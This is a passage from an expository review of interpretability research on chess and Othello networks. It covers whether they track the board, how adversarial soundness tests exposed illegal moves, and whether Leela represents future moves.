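A legal-move rate of 99.8% can be weak evidence that a network tracks the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect Four in which each column holds 1,000 discs. Players drop discs into seven columns, and a move is legal unless its column is full. A program that picks a column at random, keeping no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Different positions allow the same moves until a column fills up, which happens only much later in the game.

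Their alternative compares whole continuations instead of single moves. Two lists of moves that lead to the same position must allow exactly the same continuations, and two lists that lead to different positions must differ in at least one. *Compression* measures how well a network meets the first requirement, and *distinction* measures how well it meets the second.

The researchers ran this test on transformers that had learned to predict the turns of taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks predicted a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe could read the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy. But they scored only between 0.05 and 0.50 on compression, where a perfect model scores 1. This weakness affected how they handled detours. One network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its trips validly, but only 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with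 other legal ones. The network trained on random walks coped much better with detours, as did the Othello network trained on random games in the same paper.

Vafa and colleagues didn't test chess, but their results bear on Karvonen's because their taxi networks passed both of the easier tests. The networks made legal predictions, and a probe could accurately read the location from them. Vafa and colleagues did not try to edit the encoded location, so their results can't be compared with Karvonen's on that test.

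### Soundness, and an opponent that looks for mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, took the question to chess, with a stricter standard. Let s be any legal sequence of moves, W(s) the set of legal moves after it, and m(s) the move that the network outputs. The network is *sound* if

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal s after which the game is not over.

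A sound network never plays an illegal move, whatever legal game it is given. It does not have to consider every legal move, so a network that only plays good moves could be sound. One illegal move in response to a legal game is enough to show that a network is not sound.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers of 12 layers each, one for every combination of six sets of games and four training methods. Three sets were random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three were 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games Stockfish played against other engines, and 16 million human games from Lichess. The last two sets came from Karvonen's work. Half of the networks were trained in the usual way, to predict the next move, and half were trained to spread their probability evenly over all legal moves. Some networks in each half were also trained so that a linear probe could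 read the board.

On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the three largest sets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. To look for exceptions, the researchers had each network play Black against an adversary that makes only legal moves. After a sequence s, the adversary tries each legal move a and chooses the one that maximises

max M(b | s, a), taken over all illegal replies b,

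where M is the probability that the network gives to a reply. In other words, it picks the move after which some illegal reply looks most attractive to the network. If the network tends to overlook a certain kind of check, for example, this adversary will tend to give that check. It wins if the network ever plays an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over.

Each network played 1,000 games from different ten-move openings. The adversary beat every network trained on random games at least 97% of the time, and did about as well against most of the others. None of the 24 networks is sound. The table shows how two of the ordinary next-move networks did against different opponents. The final column gives the Lichess network's results when games started from 60 random moves instead of a familiar opening.

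| How White chooses its moves | 10 million random games | 16 million human games | Human games, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make an illegal reply likely | 97.2% | about 39% | 86.4% |
| At random | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| As the network itself would | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |
| To make the probe misread the board | 54.1% | about 6% | 24.5% |

Some of the high failure rates are partly due to game length. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many networks broke down abruptly once a game passed that length. The networks trained on all legal moves were affected most, which is why even a random opponent usually "won" against them. These networks learn a separate code for each place in the sequence, and the codes beyond move 150 were never trained, which could explain the breakdown. Balogh and Jelasity instead take it as a sign that the networks have no abstract board that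 works at any length. In a second set of 24 networks, which encode places differently, some kept making legal moves past move 150, though those networks were even less sound overall.

Illegal moves were the main cause of the adversary's wins in most cases. For the network trained on 10 million random games, however, about half of the adversary's wins came from getting it to declare the game over too early, and somewhat fewer came from illegal moves.

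These qualifications don't account for the failures of the Lichess network, which had looked the soundest of all. Its failure rate against the strongest adversary rose from about 39% to 86% when the game started from an unfamiliar position. Balogh and Jelasity think it usually avoids failing by steering towards positions like those in human games. Karvonen's finding about skill doesn't explain these failures, since beginners' games on Lichess also contain only legal moves.

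### The case against the probe's board

An unsound network might still use an imperfect board. Balogh and Jelasity argue for the stronger claim that in most of their networks, the board a probe reads has no causal role in the choice of moves. They give three main reasons.

**Misleading the probe does little harm to the network.** The adversary in the last row of the table above chooses moves that most increase the probe's error. If the network relied on the board that the probe reads, damaging that board should lead to illegal moves. The attack made the probe much less accurate, but it caused the Lichess network to make illegal moves less often than random moves did.

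Making the board easier for a probe to read did not make the network better at following the rules either. Training the network and probe together raised the probe's accuracy on the Lichess network from 97.0% to 100.0% (to the nearest tenth), but the rate of legal moves barely changed, going from 99.85% to 99.83%.

**The two tasks pull in different directions.** Let x be the activations after the last layer, which feed both the probe and the network's move scores. The researchers computed two gradients,

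g_B = ∂L_B/∂x and g_M = ∂L_M/∂x,

where L_B is the probe's error and L_M the error in predicting the move. If good move predictions depended on the probe's board at this point, the directions of the two gradients should overlap. Their average cosine distance was between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 means that they are perpendicular. The activations have 768 dimensions, and in a space that large, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. So the result is what we would expect if the two tasks had nothing to do with each other at the last layer.

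**The network plays moves that are illegal even on the board the probe reads from it.** When the attack on the probe produced an illegal move, the researchers checked whether the move would have been legal on the probe's board. If so, a wrong board could explain the mistake. This was true of only 19.3% of the illegal moves for the ordinary Lichess network and 14.4% for the network trained on 10 million random games. The rest were illegal on the probe's board too. The share that would have been legal on the probe's board was higher for networks trained on little data, up to 57.5%.

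This is the weakest of the three arguments. A network could have the right board and still misapply a rule, just as a player can see all the pieces and still move one that is pinned to the king. Something like this seems to happen in the errors Balogh and Jelasity list. The most common include moving a piece that cannot legally move at that moment and breaking more complicated rules, such as those for castling. They say that only two kinds of error, moving a piece from an empty square and moving the opponent's piece, clearly point to a wrong board. The figures for the jointly trained networks, as low as 2.3%, are even weaker evidence, because their probes were almost always right and an illegal move is by definition illegal on the correct board.

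### Can both results be right?

When Karvonen edited the board that a network tracked internally, its moves changed to fit. Balogh and Jelasity, however, found almost no connection between the tracked board and the moves. The training games are unlikely to explain the difference, because both studies used the same Lichess collection. The networks differ in size, move encoding and training details, any of which could matter.

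The choice of layer is a better explanation for the different conclusions. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer. Karvonen probed every layer, and the edits worked best in the middle ones. Editing the last layer of Karvonen's smaller network did almost nothing, so testing only that layer would have led Karvonen to much the same conclusion as Balogh and Jelasity.

As in Othello, an edit at the last layer comes too late to change the choice of move, though traces of the board may still be readable there. The probes' scores fit this account. The probes that Balogh and Jelasity trained separately from the network scored at most 97.3%, below Karvonen's best of 99.6%, and were worse at identifying pieces than empty squares. They also had to label pieces as white or black instead of "mine" or "yours", which is harder for a linear probe.

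The type of test also matters. Karvonen changed the activations directly and left the moves alone. The attack on the probe changes the moves, and therefore the real position, the activations at every layer and the set of legal replies. A probe at the last layer can give the wrong board for a position that the middle layers still represent correctly. The attack would then fail even though the network was relying on its internal board.

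The explanation by layer cannot fully account for why joint training failed to reduce illegal moves, because joint training adjusts all twelve layers, including those in the middle. The networks may already have tracked the board well enough and made most of their mistakes in applying the rules. That would match the list of errors, but nobody has shown it.

To settle the question, researchers could repeat Karvonen's edit one layer at a time in Balogh and Jelasity's 24 networks, and aim their attack at a probe in a middle layer. If the edits worked in the middle layers, the two studies would be consistent, because the network would use its board there and stop using it by the last layer. If the edits failed at every layer, Karvonen's result would hold only for some ways of training a network.

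For now, the edits are the better evidence on whether a network uses its board, because they change the board while leaving the input the same. They show that Karvonen's two networks use their boards, but not that either always does, and about one move in ten was still illegal on the edited board. A network could use its board in nearly every ordinary position and still be unsound, since soundness allows no exceptions.

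### Learned rules or familiar positions

The Lichess network's trouble with random openings raises the question of how much a network can learn about the rules from human games. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, tested this by training networks to output the position after each move of a game, rather than to choose moves. The networks learned from 10 million human games with the correct positions supplied, so the results show what a type of network *can* learn about tracking a board, but not whether a network trained only to predict moves would learn the same.

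A prediction counts as exact only if all 75 parts of the position are right: the 64 squares, whose turn it is, castling rights, possible en passant captures, and two move counters. The researchers compared a transformer with three recurrent networks (SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet). A transformer can look back over all earlier moves at each step, whereas a recurrent network keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it after every move. Theoretical work had suggested that transformers would be worse at this type of task.

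The test games were either human games or random legal ones. Random games averaged 328 moves and human games 69, so the researchers also cut the random games to the lengths of the human ones. Each cell below gives the percentage of exact positions in human games, then in the shortened random games.

| Network | About 3 million parameters | About 8 million | About 18 million | About 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
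| Transformer | 26.7 / 12.4 | 74.4 / 39.1 | 99.9 / 92.5 | 99.96 / 97.4 |
| SLiCE | 41.2 / 19.4 | 96.6 / 74.7 | 99.9 / 94.4 | 99.95 / 96.6 |
| Mamba-3 | 52.0 / 26.5 | 98.1 / 81.6 | 99.9 / 97.5 | 99.99 / 99.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 49.5 / 23.7 | 99.1 / 88.4 | 99.9 / 98.1 | 99.96 / 98.7 |

The recurrent networks did much better than the transformer at the two smaller sizes. At the largest size, the transformer matched them on human games and did better than SLiCE on random ones.

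The same rules apply in human and random games, and every move in the random games also occurs somewhere in the training set. A network that had learned the rules completely would therefore do equally well on both. The medium-sized transformer, with 8 million parameters, was exact about half as often on random games as on human games, so much of its success depended on positions that look like human play. With more parameters, the gap shrank to a few percentage points. Because random games soon reach positions that no human game resembles, the largest networks had evidently learned most of what the rules require.

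Even a small gap in accuracy per position adds up over a game. The largest transformer got every position right in 99.6% of the human games, but in only 76.6% of the random games of equal length. Memorised positions can't explain the high score on human games, because leaving out the test sequences that also appeared in training (about 17%) hardly changed the accuracy of the largest networks. These networks seem to have learned broader regularities from human games, such as where certain pieces usually stand.

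Accuracy on full-length random games was much lower, ranging from 61.2% for Gated DeltaNet to 81.1% for Mamba-3 at the largest size. Part of the drop came from errors in counting moves. Gated DeltaNet placed every piece correctly in 87.4% of positions but got both move counters right in only 65.9%. Human games rarely last beyond move 200, so they give a network few examples of higher move numbers. Between moves 400 and 420, the transformer got the full position right 0.04% of the time, although 96% of its individual answers were still correct.

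## Does tracking the board show that a network looks ahead?

The experiments on Othello-GPT and on the chess networks trained on move lists all tested for the position after the last move in the list. None tested for a future move, so they don't show that the networks plan. A network can track the board without planning, even though people who can follow a chess game without seeing the board can usually also think several moves ahead. Othello-GPT's training games give a good reason to expect tracking without planning.

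### What random games reward

Training adjusts Othello-GPT to lower its loss. If the next move in a game is a, and the network gave that move the probability q(a), the loss is −ln q(a). Averaged over many games that begin with the same moves, this comes to

L = −Σ p(a) ln q(a), summed over the possible next moves a,

where p(a) is the share of those games in which a comes next. The average is lowest when q(a) equals p(a) for every move.

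Suppose a program generates the training games by choosing uniformly at random among the legal moves. In a position with five legal moves, the best prediction gives each a probability of 0.2, for a loss of ln 5, or about 1.61. To make this prediction, the network has to identify the five legal moves, which depend only on the current position. Information about which move wins a corner or loses the game cannot lower the loss, because the program doesn't use it to choose moves. Favoring the strongest move would raise the loss. If the network gave that move 60% and the other four 10% each, its average loss would be 1.94.

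Now suppose the program picks uniformly from all *finished games* instead. A position allows two moves, and 30 finished games continue with the first and 10 with the second. The correct probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, which give a loss of 0.56, compared with 0.69 for an even split. Both moves are legal, and they differ only in how many ways the game can continue. A network trained on such games would predict moves better if it had information about possible continuations.

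In the original paper, Li and colleagues describe the 20 million random games in two ways. They write that they produced them by "uniformly sampling leaves from the Othello game tree", where a leaf is a finished game, but they also describe the data as legal but otherwise random moves. Li released the code as *Othello World*, under the user name likenneth. Its instructions offer the games for download but do not mention the sampling method. Later accounts are clearer. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes games made "by choosing a legal next move uniformly at random". Nanda and colleagues, including Wattenberg, a co-author of the original paper, also write that the moves are "uniformly chosen".

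Sampling finished games uniformly would also be very hard. At every turn, the program would have to count the finished games reachable through each legal move, and Othello has far too many. The program therefore almost certainly chose uniformly among the legal moves, so the calculation with five moves applies.

In championship games, by contrast, the players are trying to win, so the frequencies p(a) reflect what good players expected to follow from each move. A network that could foresee the same things would predict those frequencies better. When Li and colleagues repeated their square-by-square edits on the network trained on championship games, many discs affected its predictions besides those that make a move legal.

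This shows that the championship network learned something about strategy, but not that it looks ahead. It could have learned that strong players prefer corners and avoid the squares next to them, a pattern it could apply using only the current board. Training gave the network with the strongest evidence of state tracking no incentive to look ahead. The championship network did have that incentive, but probes read the board from it less accurately.

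Chess networks divide in a similar way. Karvonen's networks learned to predict the moves of human players, who think about consequences. Half of Balogh and Jelasity's networks learned to give all legal moves equal probability, so the rules alone determine the correct output, even when the training games are Stockfish's.

Chess legality involves a little foresight, because a move is illegal if it leaves the player's own king open to capture. A network could check the position after each move, which would be very modest look-ahead, or it could learn to recognise pinned pieces on the current board. A high rate of legal moves doesn't show which method the network uses.

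How far ahead a network computes seems to vary with the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a network's activations contain about later tokens before the network produces its first token. This information mostly concerned the next few tokens in networks that generated strings from a formal grammar, but it extended much further in networks trained to find long paths.

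### Features computed for later predictions

Training that doesn't reward look-ahead could still produce it, since networks learn some things that don't help with the next prediction. For example, many discs on an Othello board don't affect which moves are currently legal, but probes can still read them from Othello-GPT. One might take this as a sign that the network looks ahead.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations of how such features can arise. Because predictions of later moves use activations from earlier ones, training that lowers the loss at the 20th move also changes what the network computes at the 10th. The network may learn to compute something at the 10th move that is useless there but helps later, which Wu and colleagues call *pre-caching*. Alternatively, whatever helps with the 10th prediction may happen to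 help with the 20th as well, which they call the *breadcrumbs* explanation.

To separate the two, they trained some networks *myopically*, blocking the path by which later losses adjust earlier computations. They first tried this on an artificial task in which the network receives a number xₙ at each step. Its correct output is usually xₙ itself, but with probability p it is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀).

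Computing sin(10xₙ) at step n doesn't help with the output at that step, but it saves work later. With p = 0.1, the ordinary network reached a scaled loss of 0.016. The myopic network reached 0.97, not far below the 1.26 a network would get by always outputting zero. Probes detected sin(10xₙ) in the ordinary network's first layer at step n, so the network had learned to compute it ahead of time for later steps.

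On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. A small language model with GPT-2's architecture reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier tokens reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore still got most of the benefit of earlier tokens without any deliberate preparation. In a family of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size.

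In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) applied this idea to Othello. They trained a transformer on random games and, at each point in a game, separated the squares that affect the next legal moves from those that don't. They then repeated the training run and split every update into three parts. The first comes from the next prediction and the second from later predictions. The third comes from the network using the same weights at every move, so that a computation it learns for one stage of the game also runs at the others.

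The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much each part contributed to the network's representation of a square. If an interval includes zero, that part's effect is unclear.

| Source of the update | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Other squares |
|---|---|---|
| Next prediction | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Later predictions | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared weights | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

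The network learned the other squares through later predictions and shared weights, with no clear help from the next prediction. Probes read these squares less accurately, especially in the deeper layers. This helps explain why Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks often treat different boards alike when they have the same legal moves.

A network that stores who owns a disc because the owner may matter ten moves later is storing a fact about the present board, not looking ahead. The stored fact does not identify any future move, and the current prediction does not depend on it.

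A network could in principle also work out in advance which moves would be legal after each possible reply. It would then represent future positions, but it would meet the definition of look-ahead only if its present choice also depended on them. When the training moves are uniformly random, any resulting preference among legal moves would raise the loss.

Preparing for later predictions is also separate from being able to predict later tokens. Rofin and colleagues trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the activations of Gemma 2, a language model from Google. If pre-caching made these predictions possible, the map should have relied most on the features that mainly affect later predictions. At every distance they tried, it relied on those features less than on features that serve the next prediction. They take this as strong evidence for the breadcrumbs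 explanation. The evidence comes from a single model and a linear map, and by "look-ahead" they mean only that later tokens can be decoded, which is a weaker condition than the one used here.

In a board game puzzle with one best line of play, the position determines the later moves, so a network that represents the board already carries information about them. A probe that predicts a future move may be computing it from that board representation, even if the network does not look ahead.

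*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an image model fine-tuned to draw its next move on a picture of the board. The researchers trained probes on 20,000 puzzles to predict the squares of the opponent's reply and the model's follow-up. As a control, they also trained probes on a plain description of the board, with and without the correct first move.

The fine-tuned model's activations predicted both future moves better than either description did. Activations from the model before fine-tuning did only about as well as the board description, so the extra information came from learning to play. This is evidence that the activations contain information about future moves that a simple probe can't get from the board, but it does not show that the model uses that information to choose its move.

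### Value estimates and strong play

A value estimate depends on the future too, but it need not involve any particular future move. It can be written as

V(s) = E[z | s],

the average result z of games that continue from position s. A player with an extra queen usually wins, so a network can estimate the value fairly well by counting pieces. In the knight puzzle, it might rate White's chances highly because Black's king is trapped near an open column, without representing the rook's move to h4. The same applies to the games sampled by their endings. A network could learn to guess the proportions of 30 and 10 from general features of the board, without following any of the 40 games.

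Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues showed in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) that value estimates can support very strong play. They had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, estimating the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion examples. They trained transformers to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move, without giving the transformers any search program.

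The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was right. Memorization can't explain the puzzle score, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training set.

The network scores one move at a time, so the player runs it once for every legal move (about 30 in a typical position) and picks the move with the highest score. This is often described as grandmaster chess in a single pass, which is not quite accurate. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that outputs a move in one pass. In a comparison of small networks, that version solved 65.7% of puzzles, against 83.3% for the one that scores each move, although much of the gap came from the one-pass version having fewer training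 examples.

Ruoss and colleagues write that their player "cannot explicitly plan ahead" and that its success on puzzles relies entirely on good value estimates. Jenner and colleagues point out that the network resembles Leela in design and strength, and suggest that it may have learned to look ahead internally. Both could be right, because a network without an external search program might still look ahead internally. Stockfish's estimates come from searching many lines, and a network could learn to imitate the results with or without representing those lines.

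In the study, with the total number of parameters held fixed, networks with 2 layers solved 54.7% of puzzles and networks with 16 layers solved 81.3%, while 32 layers brought no further gain. These results don't settle whether the networks look ahead, because extra layers could let a network follow a line of play step by step but could also allow more elaborate pattern recognition.

The other detail is a weakness in winning positions. In one game, a small version of the network could have forced checkmate in three of its own turns with a knight check on h6, but it played a different knight check that took five. The training data rated every forced mate at 100%, so training did not favour the faster one, and at the next turn the network might switch to yet another mating line. Ruoss and colleagues sometimes had to let Stockfish choose among the winning moves so that the network would finish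 its games. One would expect this behaviour from a player that could recognise a won position without planning a particular win. However, a network that represented both mates might do the same, because its training scored them equally.

Strong play is therefore a reason to search a network for look-ahead. In the interview with Filan, Jenner says that Leela's strength was the main reason to expect something interesting inside it.

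### When the network is given the board

The inference also fails in the other direction. Leela receives the current position as input, so even strong evidence that it represents future moves doesn't show whether a network can work out a position from a list of moves. Jenner and colleagues call the research on board tracking "orthogonal" to their own.

Two simple programs show that tracking the board and looking ahead are independent. One replays the list of moves perfectly and then picks a legal move at random, so it tracks the board without looking ahead. The other receives a diagram of the current position each turn and searches ten moves deep. It has to update the board for the moves in its search, but it never has to reconstruct the position from the moves already played.

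Researchers sometimes combine the two findings. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess language models, cites the look-ahead result for Leela and then Karvonen's result on board tracking. It concludes that "strong chess models" develop representations of the board, of tactical consequences and of the players. Each part of this conclusion has some support, but the evidence comes from different networks. Karvonen did not test for future moves, and Leela did not have to reconstruct the board.

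The two abilities could still be connected in a network that sees only moves, because it would need some internal substitute for the board before it could reliably look ahead. Jenner suggests in the interview that researchers could test whether chess networks trained on move lists use the board they represent to plan, but he expects this to be harder than the work on Leela. The probe gives an imperfect picture of the board, and these networks play much worse than Leela, so they may not plan at all. No such test appears to have been published.

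Karvonen's method of editing the board could be a first step in testing for look-ahead. A researcher could give the network a game that leads to the knight puzzle, then edit the board represented in the network's middle layers so that a black piece guards h4. The knight move would still be legal on the edited board, but it would no longer win. If the move's probability fell much further than after similar edits elsewhere, the network's choice would depend on a fact that matters only because of the rook's later move. A learned rule about the arrangement of the pieces could have the same effect, so the researcher would also need to find the rook's move to h4 in the activations and show that disturbing it makes the network less likely to play the knight move.

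## Does a chess network represent its own future moves and use them?

Leela receives the current position as its input, so researchers can look for future moves in its activations without first showing that it tracks the board. Leela scores its present move from the activations on that move's two squares, and Jenner and colleagues guessed that it handles future moves in a similar way. If so, in the knight puzzle the activations on h4 should carry information about the rook's mate before White has played the knight to g6.

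Jenner and colleagues originally planned to look for whole future positions. In a post about the project, they explain that nobody knew what format Leela would use for a position that might or might not arise, the kind of labelling problem that had produced misleading results in the first Othello probes. A single move on known squares was easier to look for than a whole position.

### Puzzles that a weaker network misses

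Look-ahead should matter most where a quick judgement of the present board goes wrong. Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a principal variation of at least three moves. They kept a puzzle only if it passed three tests:

1. A weak network finds it hard. They used Little Demon 2, a chess network with only 390,000 parameters, and dropped any puzzle where it gave more than 10% to any of the solver's moves in the principal variation.
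2. Leela solves it, giving at least 50% to each of those moves. If Leela failed, nobody would know which line to look for inside it.
3. The opponent's reply is obvious, in that even the weak network gives it at least 50%. If Black had two good replies, White's next move would depend on which one Black chose, and there would be no single third move to find.

This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set. The researchers chose the cut-offs by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them to the results. They had found the same effects before using the weak network as a filter, but these were often small and noisy.

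The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the first two moves land on the same square, from 47% to 83%. This usually happens because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it, as in the knight puzzle. The results therefore come mostly from sacrifices, which are a small part of chess.

To find an altered version of each position for patching, a program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece to an empty square. The researchers kept a candidate only if

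- Leela's probability for the original winning move fell below 10%,
- the weak network's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2, and
- Leela's value head did not rate the new position as much better for the player to move.

The condition on the weak network removes crude changes, such as a new enemy pawn that attacks the square where the piece lands. The condition on the value head removes positions where the old move drops only because a far better move has appeared. From the candidates that passed, the researchers chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, which lies between h4 and the king on h8, so a piece there blocks the rook's check.

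### Damaging the activations on h4

The researchers then patched activations from the altered position into the original run, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell.

In the knight puzzle, the square with the largest effect changes from layer to layer. In the early layers it is h6, the only square where the two inputs differ. In the late layers it is g6, because Leela scores the knight move partly from the activations there. Both results could be predicted from the architecture. In the middle layers, however, it is h4, a square that neither the alteration nor the knight move involves.

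The averages over all puzzles show the same pattern. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the winning move's log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%. This comparison is demanding because it uses the largest of about 60 effects in each puzzle.

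Patching the square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where the reply lands on a square not shared with the other moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network does not lower its evaluation of its own first move. If the second explanation is right, patching could miss a representation of the reply even if Leela relied on it.

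The result for h4 shows that Leela uses information stored at that square, but not what the information is. It could be the rook's future move, or it could be a fact about the present board, such as that a white rook can reach h4 safely or that nothing stands between h4 and the king. The altered position would change those facts as well.

### From h4 to g6

Information stored at h4 can influence the choice of the knight move only if it reaches a square that Leela uses to score that move. To find the route, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn. L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than any of the other 359 heads.

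In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 weights is the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's, which in the knight puzzle means from h4 to g6. Setting that weight to zero lowered the winning move's log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The layer where this transfer happens also fits the patching results, in which the third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's square dominates after layer 12.

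General damage to the network can't easily explain an effect that large from removing just one of about 1.5 million attention weights. But in most puzzles the effect was smaller than 1.5, so Leela must have other ways to bring this information to the first move's square.

Another experiment looked at the consequences of the third move. The researchers inspected attention weights and found 22 "knight heads," 27 "bishop heads" and 29 "rook heads," which mostly connect squares that the named piece could move between. If Leela uses the rook heads to compute what a rook on h4 would attack, then blocking the information that leaves h4 through those heads should make the knight move less likely, while blocking it through the knight or bishop heads should not.

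They ran that test, choosing the heads in each puzzle to match the piece that makes the third move. They left in place the connection back to the piece's starting square (d4 in the example), so that Leela could still process the move itself but not what follows from it. They used only puzzles whose principal variation continues after the third move, so the knight puzzle, which ends in mate on that move, illustrates the method but is not in the sample.

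The log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the information leaving a random square, had little effect. Of the interventions, this one comes closest to showing what the information is about, because the effect depends on which kind of piece *will* stand on the square. But the information could still be a fact about the present board, such as "a white rook can reach h4", which Leela might send through the same heads.

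In the interview with Filan, Jenner says that small interventions often cut the probability of the best move from 50% or 60% to about 10%, but had no effect in some puzzles. The effects were generally much weaker in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, zeroing L12H12's other 4,095 weights did more harm than zeroing the single one, so the head may have another function there. Jenner also reports, from informal checks, that the mechanisms are much rarer in random positions than in the selected puzzles. The mechanisms also appear in puzzles that Leela gets wrong, where Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects.

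Jenner guesses that Leela does some look-ahead in every position, because a network would have trouble switching off a whole mechanism, but that simpler cues are often enough to choose a move without it. The experiments do not test this. If an intervention has no effect, the look-ahead may have been absent, or Leela may not have needed it.

### Reading the rook's move

To test whether the activations identify the third move, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that works in two steps. It starts from t₁, the square where the first move lands, which they take from Leela's own output. For every square y, it then estimates the probability that the third move lands on y:

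Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [ h(y)ᵀ Uᵀ V h(t₁) + c ].

Here h(y) is the vector of 768 activations on square y after a given layer. U and V are learned matrices that each reduce such a vector to 32 numbers, and c is a learned constant. To score a square, the probe multiplies the two sets of 32 numbers entry by entry and adds the products. The softmax then turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The probe is called *bilinear* because the score is linear in each of the two vectors when the other is fixed.

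The second step finds the square s₃ that the piece leaves, using the same formula with separately trained matrices:

Pr(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax over y of [ h(y)ᵀ U′ᵀ V′ h(t₃) + c′ ].

In the knight puzzle, the probe starts with g6. It should give h4 the highest score in the first step and d4 in the second.

The researchers trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Using the activations after layer 12, it named the third move's landing square correctly in 92% of the test puzzles. The same kind of probe scored 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. (The paper's summary gives 92% as the accuracy for the move as a whole, but the results it plots are for the landing square.)

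The formula has the same form as the one an attention head uses to compute its weights. Jenner and colleagues chose it because L12H12 so often gave its largest weight to the link between these two squares. This head in Leela already picks out the third move's landing square in many puzzles, and removing the resulting weight makes Leela's choice of move worse. This connects the probe to the interventions, but only loosely, because the researchers trained the probe's matrices from scratch rather than taking them from the head.

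### How much does the board give away?

Because each puzzle has only one best line, the probe might be computing the third move from facts about the current board. The comparison with a random network rules out only the possibility that the probe does nearly all the computation itself from a scrambled version of the input. A trained network could represent the current board in a form much easier for the probe to use, with attacked squares and exposed kings already marked, without representing any future moves.

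*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (November 2026) describes a stricter control for its chess-drawing image model. It compares the model's activations with a description of the board that includes the correct first move. It leaves out the squares of earlier moves in the line, because the probe could otherwise have succeeded just by detecting the mark that the model was about to paint.

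For each square, the board description lists the pieces on all the squares around it. The table gives each probe's average precision on 3,679 test puzzles, which is 100% only when the probe ranks the right squares above all others.

| What the probe receives | Opponent's reply | Follow-up move |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Board | 32.1% | 38.0% |
| Board and correct first move | 40.9% | 41.4% |
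| Image model before chess training | 39.2% | 39.0% |
| Image model after chess training | 47.8% | 47.1% |

The trained model's scores are well above chance, but a probe that receives only the board and the first move achieves about 85% of that improvement. The remaining 7.0 points for the reply and 5.7 for the follow-up are hard to explain without some representation of the future, and neither gain is likely to be due to chance.

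Nobody has published the same control for Leela. Its 92% is the accuracy in naming one square, on puzzles chosen to have a predictable line, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Still, the image model's results suggest that much of the gap between 15% and 92% could come from information available in the board and the first move. The control is imperfect, because a linear probe can do little with a plain list of pieces, and a network that had computed useful facts about the *present* board could also give the probe an advantage.

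A related video model in the same study learned to draw its move, the opponent's reply and the moves after that, but it did not use this future line to choose its first move. Forcing the frames of the reply to show either a refutation of the first move or a weak answer to it changed that move in only 0.8% of 1,000 puzzles. Training on whole lines still improved the model's choice of first move, which was right in 41.7% of puzzles, against 33.7% for a version trained on first moves alone.

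### Damaging a representation and rewriting it

The probe shows that Leela's activations contain information about the third move, and the interventions show that Leela uses information on the third move's square. The two results do not establish that this is the same information. The Othello edits did show that the network used the information the probe had found, because writing a chosen board into Othello-GPT produced the moves that are legal on that board.

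Jenner and colleagues damaged the activations on h4 and measured how much less probable the knight move became. This is weaker evidence than rewriting a representation, because many kinds of damage can make a good move less likely, but very few would make a network switch to a particular move the experimenter had named in advance. The case for Leela therefore depends heavily on the comparisons with other squares, heads and weights.

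In late 2024, Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from Leela's activations often makes it play worse, but that other disturbances can have a similar effect. He would have liked to show that adding directions from the probe makes Leela play a different move, but said, "We don't have any results like that." No such result appears to have been published since.

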